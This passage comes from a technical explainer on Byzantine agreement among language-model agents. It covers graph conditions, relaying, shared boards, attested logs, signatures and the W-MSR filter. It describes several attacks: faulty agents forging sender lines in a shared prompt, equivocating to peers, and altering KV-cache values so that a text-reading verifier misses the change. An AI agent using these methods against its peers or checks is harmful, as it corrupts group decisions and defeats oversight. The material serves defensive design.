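Tseng and Vaidya's condition is for decisions between two options. Agents can choose among more than two by settling each binary digit of the answer separately, but they may then agree on an option no honest agent proposed. If four meeting times have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the honest agents are divided between 01 and 10, they could end up with 11. Liu's definition of validity allows this because the honest agents started with different values. If the result must be one of the honest proposals, the graph condition is no longer sufficient.

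### Deadlines and sender names

Lamport and colleagues make three assumptions about messages: each one arrives as sent, its receiver knows who sent it, and a receiver can tell when one is missing. The last assumption requires a time limit on delivery, because otherwise a receiver cannot tell a slow agent from a silent one. Harvard's lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* explain that without such a limit, no procedure that avoids random choices can cope with every possible failure of even one agent.

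Language agents' response times vary widely, so each round needs a deadline. The procedure treats an agent that misses the deadline as faulty, even if it was only writing a long answer. With a short deadline, the procedure can reach its limit of F faults even if no agent misbehaves. In a sparse graph, the deadline must also allow time for messages to pass through several relays.

The assumption about senders holds only if each sender's name comes from the connection, not the message text. If a program pastes all incoming messages into one prompt, a faulty agent can add a few lines that look like a message from A. Code that labels each message by the connection it came through prevents the forgery from being counted as A's vote.

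### Repeating messages word for word

An honest relay in these proofs passes on exactly what it received, but language models tend to summarise and paraphrase. Even a faithful paraphrase causes trouble, because the receiver looks for F+1 identical copies. If three honest relays each word the same answer differently, the receiver gets no two matching copies.

How much content relays lose depends on the model and its instructions. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave chains of six relays a briefing with twelve facts and had each relay rewrite the previous one's message in one of five formats. With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format, and all of them survived when the relays were told to use ordinary prose and keep names and numbers exactly as written. With a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, between 61% and 82% of the facts survived, and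 the same instructions worked best.

These losses matter more when one path is already compromised. With F = 1 there are three paths, and if a liar sits on one, both of the others must deliver a fact intact. If each path had six relays and losses were independent, both would succeed 37–67% of the time with the small model and at least 95% of the time with the strong one. Shorter paths should do better, but even a 5% failure rate is a serious weakness in a procedure meant to guarantee the result.

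Relays without careful instructions do worse. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a chain of 15 agents in which the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster without the instruction to be as accurate as possible. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a text became distorted as models repeatedly translated it from one language to another. Stricter prompts and less random sampling reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. Zeng's chains probably held up better because the relays only had to restate the message.

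A relay must also pass on apparent mistakes unchanged. If S votes "no" and A thinks S meant "yes", A still has to report "no", or B will receive conflicting accounts of an honest vote. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one partway through some of the small model's chains. The wrong name was still present after three more relays in 83–100% of cases, depending on the format, which is the right behaviour for passing on votes. However, the wrong name didn't contradict anything else in the message, so the test doesn't show whether a model would leave an obvious error uncorrected.

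The simplest solution is to have ordinary code, rather than the model, store each incoming message and forward an exact copy. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025) describes a small version of this. A supervising agent running GPT-4o had to pass other agents' answers to the user, and sometimes paraphrased them incorrectly. Giving it a tool that forwarded answers unchanged reduced these errors. The tool and two other changes together raised the system's benchmark performance by nearly 50%, but there is no separate figure for the tool.

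In a voting procedure, the model needs to write its vote only once, preferably as one of a fixed set of options, with any explanation kept separate. The code then forwards the votes, records their routes, discards messages with impossible or repeated routes, and counts the copies. The extra rounds and messages need no further calls to the model, so even thousands of messages may take little compute compared with generating the votes.

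Each agent's owner has to run this code honestly, and an owner who tampers with it makes that agent faulty. If one trusted operator runs the code for every agent, the agents don't need to relay messages, because the operator can act as the trusted counter. Relaying is useful mainly when the agents run on separate machines under different owners.

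## Preventing equivocation and what that saves

Relaying lets honest agents find out what a faulty agent told the others, but it takes at least 3F+1 agents and a well-connected graph. The alternative is to prevent agents from telling different peers different things. If S had been unable to do this in the opening example, three agents would have been enough to withstand one fault. According to *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012), 2F+1 agents are enough when every message reaches the whole group. Nine agents on three models could then withstand four faulty agents instead of two, which covers the failure of all three copies of one model.

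### A channel that every neighbour reads alike

The simplest method is a shared board or transcript, where each agent posts its message once for all its neighbours to read. S can still post "yes" and then "no" in the same round, but A and B see both posts in the same order. In Khan and colleagues' procedure, honest agents keep the first post, ignore later ones and replace a missing post with a fixed default, so A and B always record the same vote for S.

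The board also needs rules about who may write where. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) points out that a faulty agent that can write anywhere in a shared memory could overwrite everything the honest agents wrote. One solution is to give each agent a slot that everyone can read but only that agent can change. Agents should also write before they read. If two honest agents both do so, whichever writes second will find the other's message.

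The board's operator could show different pages to different readers, so the agents have to trust the operator or check that their copies match. If everyone can read one trusted board, each agent can count the votes itself, and the board takes the place of a trusted counter. The graph matters when there are many boards, each open only to one agent's neighbours.

### Logs that nobody can rewrite

Agents that write to each other one to one can use a log instead. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes a design in which each machine has a small trusted module that keeps a numbered list of entries. The machine's other software can add entries, but the module has no operation for changing them.

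Suppose the agents agree that each agent's vote in round 5 goes into entry 5 of its log, and S adds "yes" as entry 5. When A asks for the vote, it includes a random number. S's module returns a signed statement containing the entry and that number, so A knows the statement is fresh. To tell B "no", S would need a signed statement that entry 5 is "no", which the module cannot produce. S can add "no" as entry 6, but B won't accept that as the vote for round 5. S's only other option is to stay silent.

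The module also calculates a short code, or digest, for the whole log:

$$d_k = h(k \,\|\, x_k \,\|\, d_{k-1})$$

Here $x_k$ is entry k, the bars join the items, and h is a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Each digest depends on the one before it, so if no entries have been skipped, two readers with the same digest have seen the same history. Chun and colleagues describe a storage server that hides the latest entry from one client. The client can detect this by asking the module for a fresh statement of the last entry and its digest. A shared memory for language agents could hide entries in the same way, and the same check would detect it.

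The best place for the module depends on whom the designer distrusts. Chun and colleagues describe five options, all of which protect against outsiders who break into the main software. Only two, a service run by a trusted third party and tamper-resistant hardware, also protect against a dishonest owner, so agents with different owners need one of those. The slowdown can be small. In a test with a software module, a file system that used logs so that it needed fewer copies was only about 4% slower than one using the standard method.

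A log doesn't make its entries true. If S records a false figure, every peer receives the same false figure with a valid signature.

### Signed messages as proof of a double story

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose S includes the task and round in every message and signs the whole message, and A and B show each other what they received. If A has a signed "yes" and B has a signed "no" for the same task and round, the two messages together prove that S is faulty.

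The proof works only if it is transferable, meaning that A can check it as well as B can. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) contrasts signatures, which are transferable, with message authentication codes, which are not. Such a code depends on a key that S and B share. It convinces B that the message came from S, but it can't prove this to A, because B could have made the code itself.

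Signatures expose equivocation but don't prevent it, so the agents must compare messages before they decide. With three agents and one fault, one exchange is enough. A and B then both hold the faulty agent's "yes" and "no", and both use the default. A larger F requires more rounds, because a faulty agent can hold back its second message and show it to only one honest agent at the last moment. If messages arrive on time, more than 2F agents are enough. A relay can drop a signed message but cannot alter it unnoticed, so a message gets through if at least one path is free of faulty agents, which F+1 disjoint paths guarantee.

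### Which graphs are enough on a shared channel

Khan and colleagues found the exact condition for yes-or-no decisions when all of an agent's neighbours receive the same message, messages arrive in rounds, and links run both ways. The connectivity κ and the smallest number of neighbours of any agent, δ, must satisfy

$$\kappa \geq \lfloor 3F/2 \rfloor + 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta \geq 2F,$$

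where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The table compares this with the condition for private links.

| F | Agents, private links | Connectivity, private links | Agents, shared channel | Connectivity, shared channel | Neighbours per agent, shared channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

The connectivity requirement falls because each faulty agent has to send the same messages to all its neighbors. On private links, F faulty agents between two halves of a network can send each half different messages. On a shared channel, they have to split into two groups, with about F/2 acting as if everyone had voted "no" and the rest acting as if everyone had voted "yes". If only F/2 honest agents also connect the halves, the left half can't rule out that those honest agents and the "yes" group are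 all lying, since together they number no more than F. The right half can't rule out the same about the honest agents and the "no" group. The halves can then disagree, so 3F/2 agents between them are too few.

A shared channel saves more agents than links, because the number of neighbours each agent needs falls only from 2F+1 to 2F. To see why 2F−1 is too few, suppose an honest agent Z votes "no" and has 2F−1 neighbours. Of these, F−1 are faulty and act as if everyone had voted "no", while the other F are honest and report that everyone else voted "yes". Z must choose "no", because as far as it can tell, those F could all be lying. The rest of the network must choose "yes", because Z and the F−1 faulty agents are also F agents who could all be lying.

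The general procedure is slow because, like Tseng and Vaidya's, it tries every possible set of suspects, and there are 299 such sets with twelve agents and F = 3. Khan and colleagues also give a much faster procedure for graphs with a connectivity of at least 2F. Its number of rounds grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Each agent needs 2F neighbours anyway, so a designer can often reach that connectivity by rearranging the same links. Agents that filter locally instead of relaying need a different graph condition, (F+1,F+1)-robustness, even on a shared channel.

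*Exact Byzantine Consensus on Arbitrary Directed Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Tseng and Vaidya, 2019) relaxes Tseng and Vaidya's condition for one-way links. A suspect may now start a path, but still may not relay messages along one. Even so, the planner, coder and reviewer in the pipeline cannot be sure of agreeing on a joint vote. A shared channel stops the planner from giving the other two different plans, but the planner still can't hear them.

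### A vote in a ring of five

Five agents, numbered 1 to 5, form a ring, and each has a board that its two neighbours can read. Two neighbours per agent and a connectivity of 2 are the minimum for F = 1. If the agents used private links instead, a connectivity of 2 would be too low.

Agents 1 and 2 vote "yes", and agents 4 and 5 vote "no". Agent 3 is faulty and posts "yes" as its own vote. The ring can use a three-phase procedure from *Exact Byzantine Consensus Under Local-Broadcast Model* (Naqvi, Khan and Vaidya, 2018).

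In the first phase, the agents post their votes and relay everyone else's. Agent 3 changes the votes of agents 1 and 2 to "no" when it relays them to agent 4. Agent 5 relays both votes to agent 4 as "yes". Agent 4 can't tell whether agent 3 or agent 5 is lying, so it sets both votes aside. That leaves its own "no" and the two votes it read directly from its neighbours' boards, "yes" from agent 3 and "no" from agent 5.

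In the second phase, every agent reports what its neighbours relayed. Agent 2 reads agent 3's board, so it has seen the altered votes. Agents 1 and 5 receive matching reports of the altered votes from agents 2 and 4 by separate routes, and at most one of those reports can be false. They can also rule out agent 2 as the faulty agent, because agent 1 reads agent 2's board and saw it relay "yes". Agents 1, 2 and 5 now know that agent 3 is faulty.

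In the third phase, agent 4, which still doesn't know who lied, decides from its three votes and posts the result, "no". The other three honest agents ignore anything that came through agent 3, receive the result by way of agent 5 and adopt it.

If agent 3 had relayed honestly, "yes" would have won by three votes to two. Agent 3 changed the outcome but couldn't split the group, and two honest agents had voted for the option that won. If the links had been private, agent 2 couldn't have seen what agent 3 told agent 4. Agent 3 could have denied changing anything, and agents 1 and 5 would not have known whether to believe agent 3 or agent 4.

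The ring works only if relayed messages appear on the boards too. If agents post their own votes publicly but relay other votes by private message, nobody can catch agent 3.

### When some agents still have private channels

Many systems mix the two kinds of channel, for instance with a group chat for most agents and private calls for a coordinator. Khan and colleagues worked out the condition when at most t of the F faulty agents can equivocate. The connectivity must be at least

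$$\lfloor 3(F-t)/2 \rfloor + 2t + 1,$$

and if t is at least 1, every group of up to t agents must have at least 2F+1 neighbours outside the group. It follows that the network needs at least 2F+t+1 agents, so every possible equivocator adds one agent to the minimum.

With nine linked agents on three models and F = 3, t can be at most 2. The group withstands the failure of one model if at most two of that model's three copies can send private messages. Closing a single private channel could therefore make a tenth agent unnecessary.

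### Why deadlines still matter

Khan and Vaidya (2019), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, proved that even with a shared channel, a network whose agents cannot work in timed rounds still needs 3F+1 agents and a connectivity of 2F+1. This holds even if the agents' answers only have to end up close together. A common clock alone doesn't lower these requirements, and neither does a known limit on delivery times if agents may take any amount of time to respond.

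Suppose A estimates a cost at 10, B estimates it at 20, and C is silent. C may have crashed, so A and B have to settle without it, perhaps on 15. But C may instead be an honest, slow agent that also estimates 20, while A is lying. Both honest estimates are then 20, and B's answer of 15 is outside their range. B can't tell these cases apart, even though A told everyone the same thing. If A and B settled on 20 instead, the same problem would arise with B as the liar and C as a slow, honest agent that estimates 10.

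Clement and colleagues reached a more favourable result for a different task, in which all honest agents must receive the same message from one sender. Without deadlines, this takes 3F+1 agents if the system only prevents equivocation or only provides transferable proof, and 2F+1 if it does both.

Preventing equivocation alone doesn't stop a relay from lying. If S's message to C is delayed, C may have to rely on B's account of what S said, and B can give everyone the same false account. With signatures alone, S can still send a signed "yes" to B and a signed "no" to C. If messages between B and C are delayed, each has to decide before seeing the other's copy. Chun and colleagues' log solves both problems because each statement has an entry number that S cannot reuse and a signature that others can check.

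Ben-David and Nayak explain how this fits with the less favourable result. The 2F+1 figure applies to weak agreement, which allows the group to settle on a faulty agent's proposal. If only honest agents' starting values count, a system without deadlines needs more than 3F agents, even if the faulty ones only crash. Weak agreement may be enough for deciding which request to process next, but a vote meant to reflect the honest agents' opinions needs deadlines as well.

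Clement and colleagues also give a general way to convert a procedure that withstands crashes into one that withstands lies, but it doesn't suit language agents well. Each receiver reruns the sender's computation on the same signed inputs and compares the outputs. A language agent may answer differently when rerun, so an honest one could fail the check. The method could still work for the ordinary code that forwards and counts votes.

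### What language agents actually read

A group chat counts as a shared channel only if the same text reaches every agent's model. Software usually builds a separate prompt for each model call. It may cut old messages to save space, retrieve different entries from a shared memory, or summarise the discussion for each recipient. Two agents in the same chat can then read different versions of the discussion, even though nobody sent a private message.

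Tailored summaries are especially awkward because they are often useful. A coordinator may reasonably tell a designer and an accountant different things about the same plan. But if it tells one that the group has approved the plan and the other that approval is pending, it has equivocated. The coordinator can avoid this by posting the decision once, in a fixed form, and sending explanations separately. Before a vote, each agent's code can also compare a digest of the text that went into its prompt with the others' digests. This would catch missing or altered messages, but not different readings of the same words.

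Some agents also exchange information that doesn't appear in the text. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026), specialist agents sent a coordinator a short visible message together with their KV cache, the stored internal values from which a model continues its work. On 65 problems in which each specialist held part of the evidence, 34% of answers were exactly correct, compared with 23% when the agents sent only text. But an attacker with full access to the model could alter the hidden values and cut accuracy from 32% to 8%. A verifier that read the visible messages missed such attacks because the text still looked plausible.

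The experiment had only one coordinator, so it didn't test equivocation. With several recipients, a faulty agent could send them all the same sentence with different hidden values, and a log of the text wouldn't reveal the difference. The hidden values are too large to log, at about 279 megabytes per problem, but recording a digest of them next to the text would let recipients check that they all received the same ones.

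Brito and Baquero tested a related safeguard, a coded label that ties the hidden values to the sender, the session and the visible text. The check accepted all 774 honest transfers and rejected all 295 that had been altered on the way. A specialist could still label bad values, however. The label is a message authentication code, so a recipient couldn't use it to prove to others that the sender had equivocated, which would take a digital signature.

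### What current protocols offer

The A2A standard reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. The main operations in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* are sending a message to an agent, following or cancelling a task, and fetching an agent's description. None of them posts a message to a board that several agents can read.

A2A does provide for signatures, but on Agent Cards, the files in which agents describe themselves and their skills. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains how developers sign and verify these cards. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article on a software vendor's site, notes that signing is optional and that a valid signature doesn't show that an agent is reliable. It adds that A2A leaves identifying callers to standard web security, outside the message itself. B may therefore know that a message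 came from S but be unable to prove it to A. A designer who wants transferable votes has to add a signature, a task number and a round number to each vote.

Shared records are at an earlier stage. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2025), a presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), pointed out that this internet standards body had no standard for agent conversation records that different vendors' systems could verify. Individual authors have since proposed some. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes signed receipts for agents' actions, with each receipt linked to the one before by a hash. Agents can register the receipts with an outside service to rule out conflicting versions. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives this role to a custodian independent of the agent's operator.

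Both proposals are mainly designed to establish afterwards what an agent did. To prevent a split vote, recipients would have to check the register before they act. If B counts S's vote as soon as it arrives, the register may later prove that S equivocated, but by then A and B may already have acted on different results.

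## Graph conditions when each agent only filters what its neighbours say

Local filtering works for quantities, such as a cost estimate or the probability of an event, and needs neither relayed reports nor a shared channel. Filtering fails on some graphs that are excellent for relaying.

### The filter step by step

Agents could simply average everything they hear. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that a single agent can then draw the whole group to any value it likes by never changing its own. Their W-MSR filter (short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) prevents this. In every round, each honest agent does the following:

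1. It sends its current value to its out-neighbours and collects the values of its in-neighbours.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Among the values below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

As a formula, the new value of agent i is

$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_{j \in J_i[t] \setminus R_i[t]} w_{ij}[t]\, x_j^i[t].$$

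Here $x_j^i[t]$ is the value that i received from j in round t, $J_i[t]$ is the set of i's in-neighbours together with i, and $R_i[t]$ is the set of agents whose values i discarded. The weights $w_{ij}[t]$ add up to 1, and each is at least some fixed α > 0. The simplest choice is to weight all the remaining values equally.

The filter guarantees validity, meaning that honest agents' values stay within the range they started in, in any graph where no honest agent has more than F faulty neighbours. If a value above an agent's own survives the filter, the agent has discarded F others that were at least as high. At least one of these F+1 values came from an honest neighbour, so the surviving value cannot be higher than the highest honest value. The same argument applies to values below the agent's own. Whether the agents also reach agreement depends on the graph.

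*Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) introduced the idea, but only for complete graphs. There, an agent lists all n values, including its own, and discards the F highest and the F lowest. It then averages the lowest remaining value and every Fth one after it. W-MSR uses all the remaining values and never discards the agent's own value, because that is the only one the agent can be sure is honest.

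### Three agents, then four

Suppose A starts at 0, B starts at 10, S is faulty, and F = 1. All three are linked, and the honest agents weight the remaining values equally.

S cannot stop A and B from converging if it is a broadcasting liar. If S sends both of them 4, A hears 4 and 10, discards 10 and moves to 2. B hears 0 and 4, discards 0 and moves to 7. The gap between them falls from 10 to 5. If S sends both of them 100 instead, A discards the 100, keeps B's 10 and moves to 5, while B discards both values and stays at 10, so the gap is again 5. The gap halves each round whatever number S picks, so after ten rounds it is about 0.01.

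An equivocating S can stop A and B from ever changing their values by sending −5 to A and 15 to B every round. A receives one value above its own and one below, so it discards both and stays at 0. B does the same and stays at 10.

Adding a fourth agent ends the deadlock. A now starts at 0, B at 4 and C at 10, and S sends −100 to A and 100 to B and C.

| | Own value | From honest agents | From S | Discarded | New value |
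|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4, 10 | −100 | −100, 10 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 0, 10 | 100 | 0, 100 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 0, 4 | 100 | 0, 100 | 7 |

The gap between the highest and lowest honest values has fallen from 10 to 5. A still can't tell which of its neighbours is lying, but two honest neighbours now have values higher than its own, and it can discard only one of those values.

S slows the group more by sending A and C their own values back, 0 and 10, than by sending wild numbers, because neither agent discards the message. A moves to 1.3 and C to 8, so the gap falls only to 6.7. With equal weights, this is the most S can slow the group in one round. The older procedure of Dolev and colleagues does slightly better in this case, because it always at least halves the gap.

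### Two groups that never agree

Eight agents form two groups, 1 to 4 and 5 to 8. Each agent is linked to every other agent in its group, and four more links join the groups: 1 with 5, 2 with 6, 3 with 7 and 4 with 8. This graph has connectivity 4. Relaying with F = 1 requires only 3, so agents that relay messages could reach exact agreement despite one equivocator.

Suppose the agents filter with F = 1, and the first group starts at 0 and the second at 1. Agent 1 hears three 0s and a 1 from agent 5. It discards the 1 and stays at 0, while agent 5 discards the 0 from agent 1 and stays at 1. The same happens to every other pair, so the groups stay at 0 and 1 forever, even though all eight agents are honest.

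Larger groups don't help, because Pirani and colleagues describe the same construction for any even number of agents, with a connectivity of half that number. With a hundred agents the connectivity is 50, enough for relaying to withstand 24 equivocators, but a filter with F = 1 still stalls even when no agents are faulty. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, found the same weakness in hypercubes, a popular way of linking processors. A ten-dimensional hypercube has 1,024 agents and a connectivity of 10, but it splits into two halves in which each agent has only one neighbour on the other side.

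Connectivity counts the routes between agents, and a relayed message can use all of them. A filtering agent uses only what its own neighbours say, so the graph condition depends on whether any single agent has enough neighbours outside its group.

Adding a link between agents 1 and 6 changes the outcome. Agent 1 then receives the value 1 from two agents in the other group, can discard only one of these values, and moves to 0.2. Agent 6 moves to 0.8 in the same way. The other members of each group begin to follow in the next round, and all eight agents eventually converge.

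### Two definitions of robustness

LeBlanc and colleagues used this observation to define a property of graphs. They call a group of agents r-reachable if at least one member has r or more in-neighbours outside the group. A graph is r-robust if, in every pair of non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one group is r-reachable. The two groups together need not include every agent.

The original eight-agent graph is 1-robust but not 2-robust, because no agent in either group of four has two neighbours outside its own group. The extra link between agents 1 and 6 makes the graph 2-robust.

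A single well-placed agent is not much protection if that agent may be a liar. The stricter property, (r,s)-robustness, therefore also counts such agents. For any two non-empty groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ with no members in common, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the members of each with at least r in-neighbours outside their own group. The graph is (r,s)-robust if at least one of these three conditions holds for every such pair:

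- every member of $S_1$ is in $X_1$;
- every member of $S_2$ is in $X_2$;
- $X_1$ and $X_2$ together have at least s members.

The first two conditions are needed because a small group may have fewer than s members to count. When s is 1, the definition is the same as r-robustness.

The eight-agent graph is (2,2)-robust with the link between agents 1 and 6. For the original two groups of four, agents 1 and 6 are the two members that the third condition requires. If agent 1 is a liar that always sends 0, agent 6 still receives two zeros from the other group and moves its value towards 0.

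### The condition for each kind of fault

How robust the graph must be depends on whether faulty agents can equivocate, and on whether F limits the faults in the whole network or only those among each honest agent's neighbours.

| Faulty agents | Bound | Condition | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting liars | F-total | The graph is (F+1,F+1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
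| Broadcasting liars | F-local | The graph is (2F+1)-robust | Sufficient; (F+1)-robustness is necessary |
| Equivocating agents | F-total or F-local | The graph is (F+1)-robust after removing the faulty agents | Necessary and sufficient |
| Equivocating agents | F-total or F-local | The whole graph is (2F+1)-robust | Sufficient |

A designer doesn't know in advance which agents will be faulty, so using the exact condition for equivocators means removing every possible set of faulty agents in turn and checking what remains. The test in the last row needs only one check. It works because each honest agent loses at most F in-neighbours when the faulty agents are removed, so a graph with robustness 2F+1 keeps a robustness of at least F+1.

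The simpler test rejects some graphs that would work. Four fully linked agents withstood one equivocator in the example above, but they are only 2-robust, and the test requires 3-robustness (2F+1 with F = 1). If any one of them is removed, the remaining three are still 2-robust, as the exact condition requires. LeBlanc and colleagues showed that no graph of n agents is more robust than the complete graph, whose robustness is n/2, rounded up. A complete graph therefore passes the simpler test only if it has at least 4F+1 agents, although 3F+1 are enough. For F = 4, the test requires 17 agents instead of 13.

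The three-agent example also fits the table. Three fully linked agents are (2,2)-robust, so they withstand one broadcasting liar. Removing one leaves two agents with one neighbour each, which are only 1-robust, so an equivocator can freeze their values.

In the eight-agent graph, one extra link can be enough to move from one row to another. With 16 of the 28 possible links, the graph stalls even without a liar. Adding a 17th, between agents 1 and 6, lets it withstand one broadcasting liar, but not an equivocator. If agent 1 is faulty, it could send −5 to its own group and 15 to agents 5 and 6. No honest agent would then have more than one honest neighbour in the other group, and none would change its value. An 18th link, between agents 3 and 8, solves this because the two added links share no agents, so one equivocator can compromise only one of them.

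Broadcasting liars are harder to tolerate under the F-local bound because it does not limit their total number. Suppose an agent hears only from F liars that repeat its own value back to it and F honest agents with higher values. The agent discards all F honest values and keeps the liars' values, so its own value never changes. LeBlanc and colleagues built a 2F-robust graph in which this happens to one agent at the bottom of the range and another at the top. For F = 1, the graph has ten agents. 2F-robustness alone therefore does not guarantee agreement.

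A two-way graph that works for the filter also works for relaying. For broadcasting liars, (F+1,F+1)-robustness guarantees that each agent has at least 2F neighbours and that the graph's connectivity is at least ⌊3F/2⌋ + 1, which are the thresholds Khan and colleagues proved for relaying on a shared channel. The two groups of four show that a graph can work for relaying but not for the filter.

### Why a less robust graph fails

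Vaidya and colleagues worked out the exact condition for equivocators at about the same time as LeBlanc and colleagues, in terms of dividing up the agents. Set aside any group of up to F suspects, and divide the rest into a left group, a right group and a possibly empty middle group. At least one of the following must then be true:

- some agent on the left has at least F+1 in-neighbours in the middle and right groups;
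- some agent on the right has at least F+1 in-neighbours in the middle and left groups.

This must hold for every such division in which the left and right groups both have members. It is the same requirement as (F+1)-robustness after removing the suspects.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose it fails for some division. The agents on the left start at 0, those on the right start at 10, and any in the middle start somewhere in between. The suspects are faulty and send −5 to the left, 15 to the right, and something between 0 and 10 to the middle.

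An agent on the left receives 0 from its own group, −5 from the suspects and higher values from at most F others. If the suspects are lying, all the honest values are 0 or higher, so the agent must not go below 0 under the validity condition. If the agents with higher values are lying, the honest values are −5 and 0, so it must not go above 0. The agent can't tell which group is lying, so it has to stay at 0. By the same reasoning, every agent on the right stays at 10. The next round starts the same way, so the two sides never get closer.

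This argument applies to any rule, including the W-MSR filter, that calculates an agent's next value from its current value and its neighbours' latest messages, and keeps that value within the range of the honest agents' current values. If a graph fails the condition, averaging differently cannot solve the problem. The agents would need a different kind of procedure, such as one that relays messages.

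When each agent only filters what its neighbours say, at least F+1 agents outside a group must have links to the same member of it. Tseng and Vaidya's condition for relaying over one-way links is otherwise the same, but it allows those links to lead to different members.

Vaidya and colleagues show that a graph can fail for F = 2 even with the minimum number of agents, 3F+1 = 7, and the minimum number of in-neighbours per agent, 2F+1 = 5. In their example, agents numbered 0 to 6 form a ring, and each sends its value to the next five, so each hears from everyone except the agent immediately after it. The graph fails when 5 and 6 are faulty and the rest are split into 0 and 2 on the left and 1, 3 and 4 on the right. Some agent would need three in-neighbours on the opposite side, and none has them. Agent 0 hears only from 3 and 4 on the right, agent 2 hears only from 1 and 4, and the left has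 only two agents. Relaying would still work, since 1, 3 and 4 each send to at least one agent on the left.

Vaidya, Tseng and Liang's follow-up report, Part II of *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012), gives an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. Whichever agents are removed, up to F of them, and whichever incoming links each remaining agent then loses, up to F per agent, some group of agents must still be able to reach everyone else, directly or through others. The two groups of four fail this condition because each agent can lose its one link to the other group, and then neither group can reach the other.

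The necessity argument is different for broadcasting liars, because they can't send −5 to one side and 15 to the other. If a graph is not (F+1,F+1)-robust, it contains two groups in which at most F agents in total have at least F+1 in-neighbours outside their own group. Suppose those agents are the liars and never change their values, and one group starts at the lowest value and the other at the highest. Each group still has at least one honest member, which has at most F in-neighbours outside its group and so discards all their values.

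### Why a robust graph is enough

The highest value held by any honest agent can never rise, and the lowest can never fall, so each must approach a limit. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the two limits are equal by supposing that they differ and deriving a contradiction.

After enough rounds, the highest and lowest honest values are very close to their limits. The agents near the upper limit and those near the lower limit form two groups with no members in common. By robustness, one of these groups, say the upper one, contains an honest agent with at least F+1 neighbours outside the group. Those neighbours all have lower values, and the agent can discard at most F of them. At least one lower value therefore enters its average with a weight of at least α and pulls the agent away from the limit.

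In each further round, at least one more honest agent leaves one of the two groups. No honest agent joins, because each one keeps part of its own value and the proof narrows the groups slightly each time. After at most as many rounds as there are honest agents, one group has no honest members left. If it is the upper group, every honest value is below the upper limit. This is impossible, because the highest honest value can only fall towards that limit, never past it, so the two limits must be the same.

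The proof also shows why equivocators require a stricter graph condition. A liar that broadcasts sends all its neighbours the same value in each round, so it can be placed in the upper group, the lower group or neither, and honest agents' links to it still count. An equivocator may send a value near the top to one neighbour and a value near the bottom to another, so it has to be left out of the proof, and the links among honest agents must be enough on their own.

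### How many rounds the agents need

In a complete graph, Dolev and colleagues' procedure divides the gap between honest values in each round by at least

$$c = \left\lfloor \frac{n-2F-1}{F} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

With the minimum of 3F+1 agents, c is 2, and with 20 agents and F = 2, it is 8. Filtering also takes few messages. Thirteen agents send 156 messages per round, so ten rounds take 1,560 and reduce the gap to less than a thousandth of its original size. For the same group, the basic relaying procedure needs 108,384 messages to settle a single vote, though it produces exact agreement.

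The agents also have to know when to stop. In Dolev and colleagues' procedure, each agent calculates how many rounds to run from the range of values it hears in the first round. In a complete graph, that range must include all the honest agents' values. Suppose the four agents in the example above use this procedure and want to end within 0.1 of each other. B and C hear values that span 100 and plan ten rounds. A hears −100 and 10, a span of 110, and plans eleven. An agent that stops before the others marks its last message as final, and the others keep using that value. S can delay the group by sending larger numbers, but sending 100 million instead of 100 adds only 20 rounds.

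In a sparse graph, an agent doesn't hear every starting value and can't do this calculation. The designer has to know roughly how far apart the values may be and fix the number of rounds in advance. The proven bounds are little help with this. Vaidya and colleagues showed that for a closely related filter, the gap shrinks every l rounds by a factor of at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha^l}{2}.$$

Here l is the number of steps influence needs to spread from one part of the network to the rest, and it can be as high as n−F−1. With 20 agents, F = 2 and seven in-neighbours each, α is 1/4 and l could be 17. The formula then guarantees only that the gap halves within about 400 billion rounds.

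Actual convergence can be much faster. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents for 200 rounds on a (2,2)-robust graph in which the best-connected agent broadcast false values. With plain averaging, the liar pulled the other agents' values outside their original range and kept them from agreeing. With the filter, the others reached consensus within that range, though the liar could still choose where in the range they ended up.

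A small gap between the agents' values is not enough if the group needs one exact answer. Suppose the agents are choosing a meeting time and their values have converged to between 2:14 and 2:16. If each rounds to the nearest half hour, some will choose 2:00 and others 2:30. Extra rounds may not help, because a liar with enough influence can steer the group towards 2:15. Filtering therefore suits estimates and scores better than it suits votes.

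### Changing links and late messages

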